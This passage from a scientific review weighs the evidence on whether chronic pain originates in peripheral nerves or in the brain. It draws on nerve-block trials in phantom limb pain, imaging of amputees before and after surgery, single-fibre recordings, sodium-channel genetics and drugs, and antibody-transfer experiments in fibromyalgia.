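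The blinding worked better than one might expect, given that numbness could have revealed who was receiving ropivacaine. When asked at four weeks which treatment they had received, 64 people guessed correctly, 29 guessed wrongly and 36 did not know. They guessed after rating their pain, so pain relief may explain some of the correct answers.

Some of the benefit lasted at least three weeks after the infusion stopped, though there was little sign of it after a year. If the nerves were only driving the pain from moment to moment, it should have returned in full when the infusion stopped. Ilfeld and colleagues had proposed that abnormal circuits sustain phantom pain and that several days without input would let the cortex recover. Their result fits that proposal, but they did not measure the cortex, and a long block might also have made the nerves themselves less active.

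The trial also provides evidence about short blocks, because everyone received a full dose of lidocaine through the catheters before randomisation. Twenty minutes later, median phantom pain had fallen from 5 to 0, though at least a quarter of the patients still rated their pain 2 or higher. This is a much better result than Vaso and colleagues got with blocks in the limb, perhaps partly because the trial's leg amputees received lidocaine at both the sciatic and femoral nerves. But the patients knew they were receiving an anaesthetic, and they also received a sedative and the opioid fentanyl as needed for comfort. Their lidocaine dose was 600 to 800 milligrams, compared with 20 to 40 milligrams per ganglion in Tirana, so more of it could have reached the brain through the blood.

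| Study | Site of the anaesthetic | People with phantom pain | Phantom pain after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaso and colleagues | Fluid around the spinal nerve roots | 11 | Gone in all 11 |
| Vaso and colleagues | Ganglion, 1–2% lidocaine | 13 | Gone in 11, reduced in 2 |
| Vaso and colleagues | Ganglion, 0.3% lidocaine | 15 | Gone in 10, reduced in 5 |
| Vaso and colleagues | Femoral or sciatic nerve | 2 | Unchanged |
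| Lutzenberger and colleagues | Brachial plexus | 6 | Virtually gone in 3, little changed in 3 |
| Aarhus University | Peripheral nerve | 12 | Lower than after saline |
| Ilfeld and colleagues, first dose | Brachial plexus, or sciatic and femoral nerves | 144 | Median fell from 5 to 0 |

The evidence for a peripheral source is more consistent than the evidence for the ganglion in particular. Nerve blocks in the limb relieve phantom pain in many people, which would be surprising if the ganglion were always the main source. Some phantom pain probably depends on the stump, some on the ganglia and some on both.

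*Postamputation pain* (Doshi, Dolomisiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reviews the argument that peripheral nerves are not the main driver of phantom limb pain, since long nerve blocks have not reliably produced lasting relief. But the nerves start to conduct again when the drug wears off, so we would expect the pain to return even if they were its main driver.

It remains unclear why only some amputees have phantom pain. Martin Diers, who worked with Flor, raises this question in IASP's *Phantom limb pain*, a reply to Vaso and colleagues. Every amputee loses input from the limb, and researchers have also found spontaneous peripheral input in amputees without phantom pain. Amputees with phantom pain may have more nerve firing, or firing in different fibres, or their spinal cords and brains may amplify the same firing. Diers thinks peripheral and central causes may well work together.

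### Scanning people before and after amputation

The studies that supported reorganisation had compared amputees with other people, or one side of the brain with the other. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, instead scanned the same people before and after surgery. Over seven years they found 18 candidates and completed the study with three. In the scanner, each person tapped one finger at a time, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the amputation, they tried to tap their phantom fingers in the same way. Muscles in the stump contracted when they tried, and trying activated the hand area in a way that imagining did not, so they were doing more than imagining the movement.

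The maps hardly changed. The researchers trained a computer program on brain activity from before the amputation to recognise which finger a person was moving, and then tested it on the phantom fingers. It identified the correct finger 90% of the time for one participant after 18 months, 67% for another after five years and 89% for the third after six months, all well above chance. The participant with the lowest score had lost some control of the hand before surgery. In a few analyses, activity for individual fingers was slightly less distinct. The lip area did not spread towards the hand area in any of the three, and their maps resembled those of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

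In Scientific American's *The Brain's Map of the Body Is Surprisingly Stable*, Tamar Makin, who led the research, called this "the most decisive direct evidence" for a stable map. It is more direct than comparisons between people, although three participants cannot show that large shifts never happen. *Against cortical reorganisation* had already questioned another part of the older theory, the reports that touching an amputee's face could produce feelings in the missing hand. When researchers added proper controls, people with both hands, and even people born without one, reported such feelings too, which suggests that the experimenters' questions prompted some of the reports.

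In defence of reorganisation, Diers pointed out in 2014 that Makin's earlier work had asked people to move the phantom, while Flor's group had touched the lip. Schone and colleagues did examine the lips, but by having people move them. They argue that touch and movement produce similar maps, which is plausible, but the lip-touch measurement has still not been repeated in people scanned before and after amputation. Another defence is that a preserved hand map could coexist with a new response to the face. Flor's method reduced each response to a single point, so a weak extra response in the hand area could have moved that point without displacing the rest of the map.

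Juan de los Reyes Aguilar, a neurophysiologist in Toledo, makes a different objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *The "body map" integrated into the brain does not change* (2025). Amputation leaves the sensory neurons alive, so their continuing signals could be keeping the map stable. In one of the three participants, surgeons had connected the cut nerves to other muscles. De los Reyes Aguilar expects more reorganisation after spinal cord injury, which stops those signals from reaching the brain.

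Participants in the study by Schone and colleagues contracted muscles in the stump when they moved the phantom, and contracting muscles send signals back to the brain. The experiment therefore did not separate commands leaving the brain from input arriving through the nerves. This is a serious problem for one of the study's conclusions, that signals from within the brain, such as commands to move, can maintain the brain's map of a limb after the limb is gone.

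De los Reyes Aguilar also notes that the participants' pain changed although their maps did not. One had less pain after the amputation. The other two had as much pain as before or more, and its character changed, for example from burning to cold pricks and itching. If phantom pain required a shifted map, these two people should have had one.

### Numb arms and limbs that never grew

Vaso and colleagues think that firing in the ganglia produces painless phantoms as well as painful ones. Researchers can test this in people with intact limbs, because anaesthetic can give them a phantom. Pettersen and colleagues questioned 14 patients who had a brachial plexus block for hand or arm surgery. Thirteen felt a phantom arm, usually 20 to 40 minutes after the injection. Nine felt the elbow bent at a right angle, even when the real arm lay straight on the table. After surgery they could see where the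 arm was, but the phantom did not move to match it.

Only one of the 14 people had phantom pain, a stabbing in the thumb that reached 4 out of 10 and lasted about ten minutes. Losing input for a few hours therefore often produces a phantom limb, but rarely a painful one. This is evidence against the idea that losing input from a limb is enough to make the brain generate pain, though the study was too short to detect changes that take weeks.

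The painless phantoms are harder for Vaso and colleagues to explain, since these patients had no damaged ganglia. But a plexus block leaves the ganglia connected to the spinal cord, and even healthy ganglia may fire a little. The most common sensation was tingling, which could come from fibres that the drug had only partly blocked. Eleven of the 14 patients were also sedated, and the phantoms were usually faint, with an average vividness of 3.3 on a scale where 10 meant a normal limb.

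Spinal anaesthesia is a stricter test because it blocks the nerve roots between the ganglia and the spinal cord. *Clinical Syndrome*, an undated clinical summary from neurosurgery.tv, states that people sometimes have phantom sensations, and rarely phantom pain, during spinal anaesthesia, and that these always disappear as the block wears off. If the block is complete, neither a neuroma nor a ganglion can be producing the phantom sensations or pain.

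Doctors have also reported amputees whose phantom pain had subsided and then returned under spinal anaesthesia, the opposite of what happened in Tirana. Vaso and colleagues call such cases rare and suggest that the injection itself briefly excited neurons in the ganglia or cord through its pressure, temperature or chemistry. Normal input from the stump may instead have been suppressing overactive cells in the cord until the block stopped it. The timing of the pain could help distinguish these explanations, because irritation from an injection should fade within minutes, whereas pain from the loss of input should last about as long as the numbness. *Development of Phantom Limb Pain after Femoral Nerve Block* describes phantom pain after a nerve block in the limb, far from the spinal cord, so irritation of the cord cannot explain every case.

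If loss of input explains phantom pain, some of that pain starts in the spinal cord or brain. However, the patient still has working nerves higher up, as after a spinal cord injury.

Phantom limbs in people born without the limb are even harder to explain by peripheral nerve activity, because these people never had a hand or foot to supply sensations. In 1997, Melzack and colleagues estimated that at least a fifth of people born without a limb have a phantom. In 2000, Peter Brugger and colleagues described a woman born without forearms or legs who had felt phantom forearms and legs for as long as she could remember. When the researchers stimulated her sensorimotor cortex with magnetic pulses, she felt sensations in her phantom fingers.

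Melzack saw phantoms in people born without a limb as evidence that genes partly build the neuromatrix. These phantoms suggest that the brain can represent a body part that never sent it a signal. But the person might also have learned the representation by watching other people or, if only one hand was missing, from the other hand. Most of the evidence is what people said when asked, and the control experiments on referred touch show how much questions can influence such answers. Phantom pain seems to be much rarer in people born without a limb than in amputees, so congenital phantoms support the brain-centred account of what it is like to have a limb more than they support the brain-centred account of chronic pain.

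### What a stable map implies for the rival positions

Owesen's bodily theory identifies a pain with the last nociceptor activation that causes the experience, which makes the state of the cortical map irrelevant to where the pain is. The injections matter much more because, if Vaso and colleagues are right, the last nociceptor activation in phantom pain usually occurs in a ganglion beside the spine. The pain would then be in the lower back, not in the stump as Owesen supposed, and an amputee who located it in a missing toe would be wrong about its position by most of a metre.

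Enactive and embodied accounts can explain a stable map, since the participants kept trying to use the hand. But if the whole living body helps to constitute experience, it is somewhat surprising that removing an arm changes the brain's representation of it so little.

If the map is stable, the brain-centred account loses one explanation of phantom pain, but it does not depend on that explanation. Melzack's version even predicts that the brain's representation of a limb will remain after the limb is lost. But a stable map cannot fully explain phantom pain, because the pain can start, change or stop while the map stays much the same. Something else must differ, either elsewhere in the brain or in the signals it receives, and the nerve-block results suggest that in many amputees the signals are at least part of the cause.

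A stable brain map of the missing hand is compatible with Aranyosi's view if surviving nerves maintain it, but not if the brain maintains it alone and the person still feels the hand. Scanning amputees during a block at the ganglia could distinguish these possibilities. If the map and the phantom both disappeared, both would depend on peripheral input. If the map survived but the phantom disappeared, the map would not be enough for the experience. If both survived a complete block, the nerves that once served the hand could not be causing the phantom or forming part of it.

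## Recording from and altering the pain fibres

A nerve block silences every fibre it reaches, so relief from a block does not show which fibres the pain depended on, or whether they were firing abnormally. To find out, researchers can record from single fibres or from the cells they belong to. They can also study drugs and inherited mutations that change pain fibres but not most others.

### Single fibres in awake people

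In microneurography, a researcher slides a fine electrode through an awake person's skin and into a nerve. Themistocleous, Baskozos and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Defining the link between peripheral neuronal activity and neuropathic pain*. They usually choose a nerve close to the surface on the top of the foot. Weak shocks to the skin, one every four seconds, make nearby C fibres fire, and each fibre's impulse reaches the electrode after a characteristic delay.

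C fibres conduct more slowly after they have been active, which helps researchers identify them. When researchers raise the rate to two shocks per second for three minutes, nociceptors slow in a different pattern from fibres for warmth, cold or light touch. The pattern also distinguishes nociceptors that respond to pressure from the mechano-insensitive or "silent" ones, which normally do not.

The same slowing reveals spontaneous firing. An impulse travelling 10 centimetres at 1 metre per second takes 100 milliseconds. If the fibre has fired a few extra times since the last shock and now conducts 1% more slowly, the next impulse arrives about a millisecond late. In *Microneurographic identification of spontaneous activity in C-nociceptors in neuropathic pain states* (2012), Serra, Bostock and colleagues looked for unexplained delays large enough to imply at least two extra impulses. In 20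 patients with peripheral neuropathic pain, they recorded spontaneous firing in a third of the silent nociceptors but none in nociceptors that respond to pressure.

This supports Serra's claim that injured nociceptors fire spontaneously, but it does not show that the firing causes the pain. If it does, the firing should differ between patients with painful and painless nerve disease. Choi, Goodwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed the recordings in *Spontaneous activity in peripheral sensory nerves*. In the median experiment, 34% of C fibres fired spontaneously in people with painful neuropathy, 12% in people with painless neuropathy and 2% in healthy people.

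The figure for painless neuropathy comes from only two experiments. Only two of the studies behind these medians had their own comparison groups, and their results disagree. One found spontaneous firing in 27% of fibres in painful neuropathy and 13% in painless neuropathy. The other found it in 7% of fibres in painful neuropathy, 11% in painless neuropathy and 4% in healthy people, which suggests that spontaneous firing is a sign of nerve damage whether or not the damage is painful. Choi and colleagues concluded that researchers call spontaneous firing a main driver of chronic pain with more confidence than the evidence supports.

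Even the first study does not show that firing is enough for pain, because 13% of the fibres were active in people whose neuropathy did not hurt. In the toy model used earlier for nerve blocks, those people may have had raised input (*I*) but a central gain (*g*) too low to bring the total above the threshold.

Microneurography also samples very few fibres. In a study comparing people with and without neuropathic pain, Themistocleous and colleagues, who include Serra, aim for up to three patches of skin per person, because people find long sessions uncomfortable and a small movement can lose the signal. The study is due to finish collecting data in September 2029. A recording from the foot also does not show where the firing began, because an impulse that starts in the dorsal root ganglion can travel outward as well as towards the spinal cord.

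### Ganglion cells removed at surgery

Surgeons removing tumours from the spine sometimes have to cut out dorsal root ganglia. North and colleagues (2019) collected 66 ganglia from 26 cancer patients and noted whether each patient had neuropathic pain in the strip of body that each ganglion served. They separated the cells, kept them in culture for more than a day, and recorded from 149 neurons, which came from 17 of the patients. Of the neurons from painful areas, 19% (20 of 106) fired spontaneously, compared with 4.6% (2 of 43) of those from pain-free areas. Neurons from painful areas also needed less current to fire.

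Some of the pain-free ganglia came from the other side of the same patient's spine. This is a better comparison than one between different patients, because both ganglia had been exposed to the same drugs and illness and were connected to the same brain. But the tumours had usually compressed the nerve roots on the painful side, and firing matched compression even more closely than it matched pain. North and colleagues found spontaneous activity in 22 of 112 neurons from compressed roots and in none of 37 from uncompressed ones. Compression could have caused the firing, which then caused the pain, or it could have caused the firing and the pain separately.

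Li, Uhelski and colleagues (2023), in *MNK inhibitor eFT508 (Tomivosertib) suppresses ectopic activity*, used a drug to stop the firing of spontaneously active neurons from painful areas. The drug blocks MNK, an enzyme that helps to control protein production. The neurons quietened within five to ten minutes and started firing again after the researchers washed the drug out. The experiment shows only that the drug can stop the firing. Li and colleagues describe this firing as the cause of the patients' pain, but nobody gave the patients the drug to see whether their pain stopped too.

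In *Human sensory neurons exhibit cell-type-specific, pain-associated differences in intrinsic excitability*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded from ganglion neurons of organ donors. They used medical records and relatives' reports to identify donors who had lived with pain, mostly in muscles and joints, though a relative's memory is only a rough guide to what someone felt. Neurons that fire repeatedly when stimulated were more excitable in those donors, but neurons that fire only once were, if anything, less excitable.

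A ganglion cell firing in a dish is presumably not in pain, and nobody is in pain because of it. This rules out the idea that such firing is pain by itself. It is consistent with both Aranyosi's peripheral mind hypothesis, which treats the firing as only one part of a pain that also includes brain activity, and Owesen's theory, which counts nociceptor activity as pain only when it causes an experience.

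### Mice awake and under anaesthetic

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized modality responses in primary sensory neurons of awake mice*, fitted a small window over a ganglion in the lower back of living mice to watch its cells. The mice's sensory neurons made a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does during firing. The researchers then cut two of the three main branches of the sciatic nerve.

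Before the injury, 15% of the neurons were active while the mice rested. This rose to about 62% three days after the injury and 73.5% after five days. In mice that had a sham operation, it stayed at about 13%. In a separate test, injured mice spent more time in a chamber where they had received spinal lidocaine than in one where they had received saline, while uninjured mice showed no preference. This suggests the injured mice had ongoing pain and were not just quicker to pull a paw away.

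When the researchers anaesthetised the injured mice with ketamine and xylazine, the share of active neurons fell to about 5%. This does not establish that activity in the ganglion depends on being conscious, although the result resembles the missing half of Craver's test for a constituent, which requires changing the experience and looking for a change in the nerve.

But the anaesthetic reached the ganglion as well as the brain. Sun and colleagues point out that ketamine alters sodium channels in sensory neurons, so it may have silenced these cells directly. This is what Baumgartner and Gebharter called a fat-handed intervention. The cells that North and colleagues studied also kept firing in a dish, so ganglion neurons can fire outside a conscious animal.

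Imaging the same mice in natural deep sleep would be a better test, because no drug would be acting on the ganglion. If the neurons stayed active, their firing would not depend on the mice being awake. If they stopped firing, sleep must affect them somehow, perhaps through the sympathetic nerves, but that would not show that their firing is part of an experience.

The experiment weakens one argument for the brain-centred account, that general anaesthesia abolishes pain solely through its effect on the brain. In these mice, the drug also removed most of the spontaneous activity in the ganglion, so the loss of pain under this anaesthetic cannot show that only the brain's activity mattered.

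The percentages need some caution because the imaging could not count individual impulses, and fitting the window draws immune cells into the ganglion, which may have made even the uninjured neurons more active than usual. All the mice were male, and five days is short for a study of chronic pain. Choi and colleagues found that in animal recordings the share of spontaneously active fibres was highest in the first eight days after injury and lower after three weeks, although few of the later recordings had proper controls.

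### Two sodium channels

Nociceptors depend heavily on two of the voltage-gated sodium channels that produce nerve impulses. Nav1.7, encoded by the gene *SCN9A*, amplifies small, slow changes in voltage, which makes the cell more likely to reach its firing threshold. Nav1.8, encoded by *SCN10A*, carries most of the current once an impulse is under way. Yi and colleagues found that both genes were more active in ganglia from donors with a history of pain.

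Some people inherit a gain-of-function variant of *SCN9A*, which makes Nav1.7 more active. *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception* (McDermott, Weir and colleagues, 2019) lists the resulting disorders, including inherited erythromelalgia, in which the feet and hands turn red and burn, often when warm, and paroxysmal extreme pain disorder, which causes sudden attacks of severe pain. Researchers have also linked these variants to more common conditions, such as painful diabetic neuropathy.

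In these disorders, a change in one kind of channel precedes the pain. This is better evidence of causation than a recording from someone whose nerves are already diseased. It does not prove that the pain starts in the periphery, because Nav1.7 also occurs in sympathetic neurons and in parts of the brain, including the thalamus and hypothalamus. But Themistocleous and colleagues note that in microneurography studies, some Nav1.7 variants increased spontaneous firing in silent nociceptors, as expected if the pain starts in the periphery.

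*SCN10A Mutation in a Patient with Erythromelalgia Enhances C-Fiber Activity Dependent Slowing* describes a patient who fits the pattern less well. The patient had burning pain and a variant of Nav1.8, but only one of ten pressure-sensitive nociceptors and one of eight silent nociceptors fired spontaneously, compared with five of 23 and four of eight in erythromelalgia patients without a known sodium channel mutation. The pain may have depended on fibres the electrode missed or on stronger responses to warmth, or a little spontaneous firing may have been enough to cause it. In any case, how much a person hurts cannot be judged from the amount of spontaneous firing in a few fibres.

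### People who have never felt pain

A person with no working copy of *SCN9A* is born unable to feel pain. McDermott and colleagues studied three adults with this condition, congenital insensitivity to pain. All three had broken bones as children without feeling pain, and none could smell, because the neurons in the nose also need Nav1.7. They felt light touch and vibration normally, but no heat or pressure within the tests' safe limits hurt them.

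Microneurography recorded 38 C fibres across the three people, and none behaved like a nociceptor. Ten resembled temperature fibres, five resembled touch fibres and 23 were sympathetic fibres. Skin samples from the lower leg contained few or no nerve fibres in the outer layer. This shortage of fibres cannot fully explain the missing pain, since some people with fibromyalgia have also lost small fibres from their skin and are in pain all over.

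The nociceptors had not disappeared completely. Mustard oil, which stings most people, caused the three participants no pain but still made their skin flush. Chemically sensitive C fibres normally cause this flush by releasing substances into the skin, so at least some endings could probably still produce impulses over a short distance. A sample of 38 could also miss a small population of nociceptors. If one C fibre in 20 were a nociceptor, a random sample of that size would contain none about 14% of the time (0.95³⁸ ≈ 0.14).

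The body's own opioids seem to contribute to these people's insensitivity to pain, so a lack of pain signals from their nerves may not fully explain it. Minett, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice*, found that sensory neurons without Nav1.7 make more enkephalin, one of these opioids. When they gave naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, to a woman born without working Nav1.7, it partly restored her ability to feel pain from heat.

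So her nociceptors must have been able to send some signals, and her own opioids had been helping to suppress them. Experiments on mice indicate that this suppression happens in the spinal cord. In *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans*, naloxone injected around the lower spinal cord reversed 76% of the insensitivity to heat in mice whose sensory neurons lacked Nav1.7. A form of the drug that cannot enter the brain or spinal cord had no effect.

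"Central" is a slightly misleading word for this mechanism. The relevant receptors appear to be on the nociceptor's endings in the dorsal horn, where they reduce the release of transmitter onto the next neuron. The cell belongs to the peripheral nervous system, but its signal fails inside the spinal cord. A recording from the leg could therefore show normal impulses in the cell without detecting this failure.

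The woman had never felt pain, yet her nervous system could apparently produce it as soon as naloxone lifted the suppression. This fits Melzack's view that the brain's capacity for pain is partly inborn. It does not show that her brain could have produced pain without peripheral input, because naloxone worked by letting more of that input through. She was also a single patient, with no earlier pain to compare the feeling with.

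### Why blocking Nav1.7 has disappointed

Drugs that block Nav1.7 have so far been weak painkillers, though they ought to be excellent ones if losing the channel abolishes pain. Pfizer's blocker PF-05089771, for example, did not relieve painful diabetic neuropathy significantly better than placebo.

This is a problem for the drugs more than for the idea that nociceptors drive pain. A person born without Nav1.7 lacks the channel for life and may have grown up with hardly any working nociceptors, whereas a pill blocks some of the channels for a few hours in an adult whose nociceptors are already in place. *Analgesia linked to Nav1.7 loss of function requires µ- and δ-opioid receptors* reports that only a complete block, with a very high dose of the pufferfish poison tetrodotoxin, reproduced some of the effects of deleting the gene. *Sodium channels Nav1.7, Nav1.8 and pain* raises the question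 of whether the rise in natural opioids also needs a complete loss of the channel. If it does, an ordinary dose of a blocker would fail to reproduce much of what protects people with the mutation.

Two findings make this explanation testable. According to *Sensory neuron–derived NaV1.7 contributes to dorsal horn neuron excitability*, Nav1.7 blockers work much better with a low dose of an opioid, or with a drug that slows the breakdown of enkephalin. McDermott and colleagues grew nociceptors from the stem cells of people with and without the channel, and found that some blockers in clinical trials also acted on other targets. So a failed trial of an unselective drug, at a dose low enough to be safe, is weak evidence about Nav1.7.

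### Nav1.8 and suzetrigine

Nav1.8 occurs mainly in peripheral sensory neurons, so blocking it is a more selective test of the periphery. Smith (2020), in *K+ Channels in Primary Afferents and Their Role in Nerve Injury-Induced Pain*, describes a mouse experiment in which fibres containing Nav1.8 also carried a light-sensitive pump that stops them firing. Shining yellow light on the paws of nerve-injured mice for long periods reduced their sensitivity to pressure and heat, and the effect outlasted the light. No drug was in the blood, so a direct effect on the brain cannot explain the result. But paw withdrawal is partly a spinal reflex, so it is an uncertain measure of pain.

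The best test so far in people is of suzetrigine, a pill from Vertex Pharmaceuticals that selectively blocks Nav1.8. American regulators approved it in January 2025 for moderate to severe acute pain. In the two main trials, 1,118 people who had abdominal surgery and 1,073 who had bunion surgery took suzetrigine, a placebo or an opioid combination afterwards. Researchers added up each patient's improvement on a 0 to 10 pain scale over 48 hours. Suzetrigine beat placebo by 48.4 points after abdominal surgery and by 29.3 after bunion surgery. Dividing by 48 gives average advantages of about 1.0 and 0.6 points on the pain scale.

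These effects are real but modest, and they concern pain from fresh wounds, where researchers agree that nociceptors are firing. Chronic pain is the harder case. In December 2024, Vertex reported a trial in 202 people with painful lumbosacral radiculopathy, a form of sciatica caused by an irritated nerve root. After 12 weeks, pain had fallen by 2.02 points with suzetrigine and 1.98 with placebo.

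Vertex pointed out that the placebo response varied between clinics, and that the drug looked better where that response was low. But selecting clinics with a low placebo response tends to make any drug look better, even a useless one. The large improvement on placebo could reflect expectation, the natural recovery of many irritated nerve roots, or people's tendency to join trials when their pain is at its worst. The trial provides no evidence that Nav1.8 drives this kind of pain, but it cannot rule out that the drug helps a minority of patients, or that the nociceptors kept firing despite the drug.

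The results in diabetic neuropathy are harder to interpret. In a 12-week trial that Vertex reported in 2023, pain fell by between 2.1 and 2.3 points on three doses of suzetrigine, and by about 2.1 points on pregabalin, an established drug that acts on calcium channels. No group received only placebo. Given how much people with sciatica improved on placebo, a fall of two points does not show that suzetrigine had any effect. The lowest dose also worked about as well as the highest, which would be a little surprising if blocking Nav1.8 caused most of the improvement. Vertex later began a larger trial with a placebo group.

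### What partial relief shows

Even if a Nav1.8 blocker reliably reduced chronic pain by half, it would not follow that half of the pain comes from the nerves and half from the brain. The table shows why by applying the toy model's formula, (*g* × *I*) + *S* − *T*, to the same four imaginary people in pain after a drug has halved the input from the nerve.

| Person | Pain before | Pain with input halved | Relief |
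|---|---|---|---|
| Injured nerve that fires too much | 5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Ordinary input, over-responsive brain | 5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Raised input, raised gain and some central firing | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| Mostly self-sustaining central firing | 5 | 4.5 | 10% |

The same reduction in input gives anything from 10% to 90% relief. Partial relief could therefore mean that the drug only partly silenced the nerve, that central neurons were contributing, or both. The average result of a trial is even less informative, because a 50% reduction in pain could mean that every patient improved by half, or that half the patients recovered completely and the rest did not improve.

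Serra and colleagues suggested using microneurography in drug studies, which would let researchers check whether a blocker had stopped a patient's nociceptors from firing. If the pain stopped when the firing did, that would be much stronger evidence for a peripheral driver than a recording or a drug trial alone could provide. Something else would have to be causing that patient's pain if it continued after the firing had stopped throughout the nerve.

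## Pain without a matching injury

Many people have chronic pain with no obvious source such as nerve damage, amputation or an inherited mutation. Fibromyalgia causes widespread pain, fatigue, poor sleep and trouble concentrating, yet doctors find no injury that would explain the pain. Complex regional pain syndrome (CRPS) usually begins with an injury, but the pain is far worse and lasts far longer than is normal for that injury. Back and joint pain can also be out of proportion to any damage visible on a scan. Researchers often cite these conditions as examples of pain that the central nervous system produces with little input from the rest of the body.

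### Tests for central sensitisation

Under the American College of Rheumatology's 1990 criteria, doctors checked for fibromyalgia by pressing on 18 points around the body, at least 11 of which had to hurt. Martins-Alves and Almeida (2026), in *Pain Mechanisms in Fibromyalgia*, explain that the tenderness extends well beyond these points. Patients are more sensitive than other people to pressure, heat, cold and electric shocks, even in places that are not usually painful. Tenderness this widespread suggests a change in something the whole body shares, such as the spinal cord and brain, rather than a local injury such as a strained muscle.

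Two other tests seem to support this. To measure temporal summation, a researcher repeats a painful stimulus, such as a pulse of heat, and asks how much each one hurts. The ratings usually climb, probably because of wind-up in the dorsal horn. They climb more steeply in people with fibromyalgia, whose pain also takes longer to fade. To measure conditioned pain modulation, the researcher causes pain in one part of the body, for example by having the person put a hand in ice water, and checks whether pressure elsewhere hurts less. In many healthy people it does, because the first pain sets off descending inhibition. A meta-analysis found that the effect is weaker on average in fibromyalgia, and in some patients the first pain makes the second one worse. Many patients are also unusually sensitive to light and sound, which a change in pain fibres alone would not explain.

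However, none of these tests measures the activity of neurons in the spinal cord or brain, and a change in the nociceptors could produce some of the same results. Suppose that each volley of impulses adds 2 units to the activity of a dorsal horn neuron, and that half of the neuron's activity fades before the next volley. Over four volleys, its activity reaches 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, a rise of 1.75. If sensitised nociceptors send twice as many impulses in each volley, it reaches 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, a rise of 3.5. This steeper rise looks like central sensitisation, although the spinal neuron responds to each impulse in the same way in both cases. Researchers can reduce the problem by adjusting the heat so that the first pulse hurts everyone equally. Even then, fibres whose response declines more slowly with repeated pulses could produce the same result as a change in the spinal cord.

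Weak conditioned pain modulation is harder to attribute to the nociceptors, because this inhibition of pain comes from the brainstem. But the weak inhibition could be an effect of years of pain rather than its cause. Martins-Alves and Almeida also note that patients vary a good deal, and that some who are clearly hypersensitive have normal results on at least one test.

Some clinicians rely on questionnaires instead. *A Manifesto in Defense of Pain Complexity* reports that scores on these questionnaires match sensory tests poorly but correlate substantially with depression, anxiety and stress. *Meditations on Methodological Issues in Clinical Investigations of “Central Sensitization” (Jonah XII)* lists published passages that use "central sensitisation" for both the heightened sensitivity and the mechanism behind it. If a doctor infers central sensitisation from a patient's tenderness and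 then uses it to explain the tenderness, the explanation is circular. These criticisms show that the tests cannot locate a change in patients' spinal cords or brains, but such a change may still exist.

### Loss of small nerve fibres

Skin biopsies from people with fibromyalgia often show too few of the thin nerve fibres that carry pain and temperature signals. According to *Fibromyalgia Pathophysiology*, Oaklander and colleagues found that 41% of biopsies from 27 patients met the standard for small-fibre disease, compared with 3% from 30 other people. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Prevalence of Small Fibre Impairment*, Galosi, Truini and Di Stefano (2022) pooled results from skin biopsies, nerve recordings and microscope images of the cornea, and estimated that 49% of patients have some impairment of these fibres (95% confidence interval 39% to 60%). Results varied between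 studies much more than chance would explain, so the figure may depend heavily on how researchers choose patients and which test they use.

A missing fibre cannot send signals, so fibre loss does not itself explain the pain. The surviving fibres might be overactive, as sometimes happens in damaged nerves. *Aβ low threshold mechanoreceptors contribute to sensory abnormalities in fibromyalgia* (Israel, Berwick and colleagues, 2025) cites recordings in which some of patients' normally silent nociceptors had begun responding to pressure, and a quarter fired spontaneously. But about half of patients have no detectable fibre loss and are still in pain. Fibre loss may be a sign of a problem in the periphery without being the cause of the pain.

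### Antibodies that make mice hypersensitive

Widespread tenderness could have a cause in the blood rather than the brain, because something in the blood could make nociceptors more sensitive throughout the body. In *Passive transfer of fibromyalgia symptoms from patients to mice*, Goebel, Krock and colleagues (2021) tested whether immunoglobulin G (IgG), the most common type of antibody in the blood, has this effect. They purified IgG from patients' blood and injected it into mice.

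Goebel (2025) reports in *Fibromyalgia syndrome* that the researchers separately tested IgG from eight people in Liverpool with severe fibromyalgia. All eight samples made the mice more sensitive to pressure within two daily injections, and seven made them more sensitive to cold. Pooled samples from Swedish patients had similar effects. The mice also had a weaker grip, moved around less at night and lost some of the small nerve fibres in their skin. IgG from healthy people had no effect, nor did patients' serum with the IgG removed.

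This experiment gave evidence about where the change was, which the clinical tests did not. The researchers removed patches of skin, with the nerve attached, from the injected mice, and the nociceptors still responded too strongly to pressure and cold. With no spinal cord or brain connected, the increased response had to come from the skin or nerve. The researchers found the antibodies in the dorsal root ganglia, mainly on the satellite glial cells that surround the neurons there, but not in the spinal cord. The antibodies also bound to human ganglia.

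The antibodies did not excite sensory neurons directly, so they probably acted through other cells. They also did not clearly reproduce severe fatigue or problems with thinking. Goebel suggests that another process might cause those symptoms and also lead the immune system to make the antibodies.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Daniel Clauw, a fibromyalgia researcher who was not involved in the study, told IASP in 2021 that he was impressed but would remain sceptical until several other laboratories had confirmed the finding. Other laboratories have so far confirmed it only in part.

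Berwick, Sahbaie and colleagues (2025), in *Postacute COVID-19 syndrome and fibromyalgia syndrome are associated with anti-satellite glial cell*, repeated the experiment at Stanford University. By the fourth day, mice given a patient's IgG were more sensitive to touch and cold than mice given a healthy person's, but the difference was gone after two weeks. They were no more sensitive to a pinch. The IgG came from one patient whose antibodies had already worked in the original laboratory, and Goebel was among the researchers. The result shows that the method works in another laboratory, but not how many people with fibromyalgia have such antibodies.

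Another group had found no effect. Berwick and colleagues point out that this group gave a single injection, did not describe the patient's symptoms in detail, and used a purification method that misses much of one subtype of IgG. The single injection is only a partly convincing explanation, because Goebel reports that one was often enough. The group with the negative result had its own evidence for a peripheral cause. Its paper *Neutrophils infiltrate sensory ganglia and mediate chronic widespread pain in fibromyalgia* (2023) reports that mice became hypersensitive after receiving patients' neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The two groups disagree about the cause of the pain but agree that the sensory ganglia are involved.

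For *Serum from Fibromyalgia Patients Activates Satellite Glial Cells in Mouse Peripheral Ganglia*, Hanani, Feldman-Goriachnik and Aamar (2026) bathed mouse ganglia for two hours in serum from 15 fibromyalgia patients or eight healthy people. The patients' serum roughly doubled the proportion of neurons surrounded by activated glia. It had similar effects on ganglia that serve the face and internal organs, which might help to explain why symptoms are so varied. But serum contains many substances besides IgG antibodies, so the experiment does not show that antibodies were responsible.

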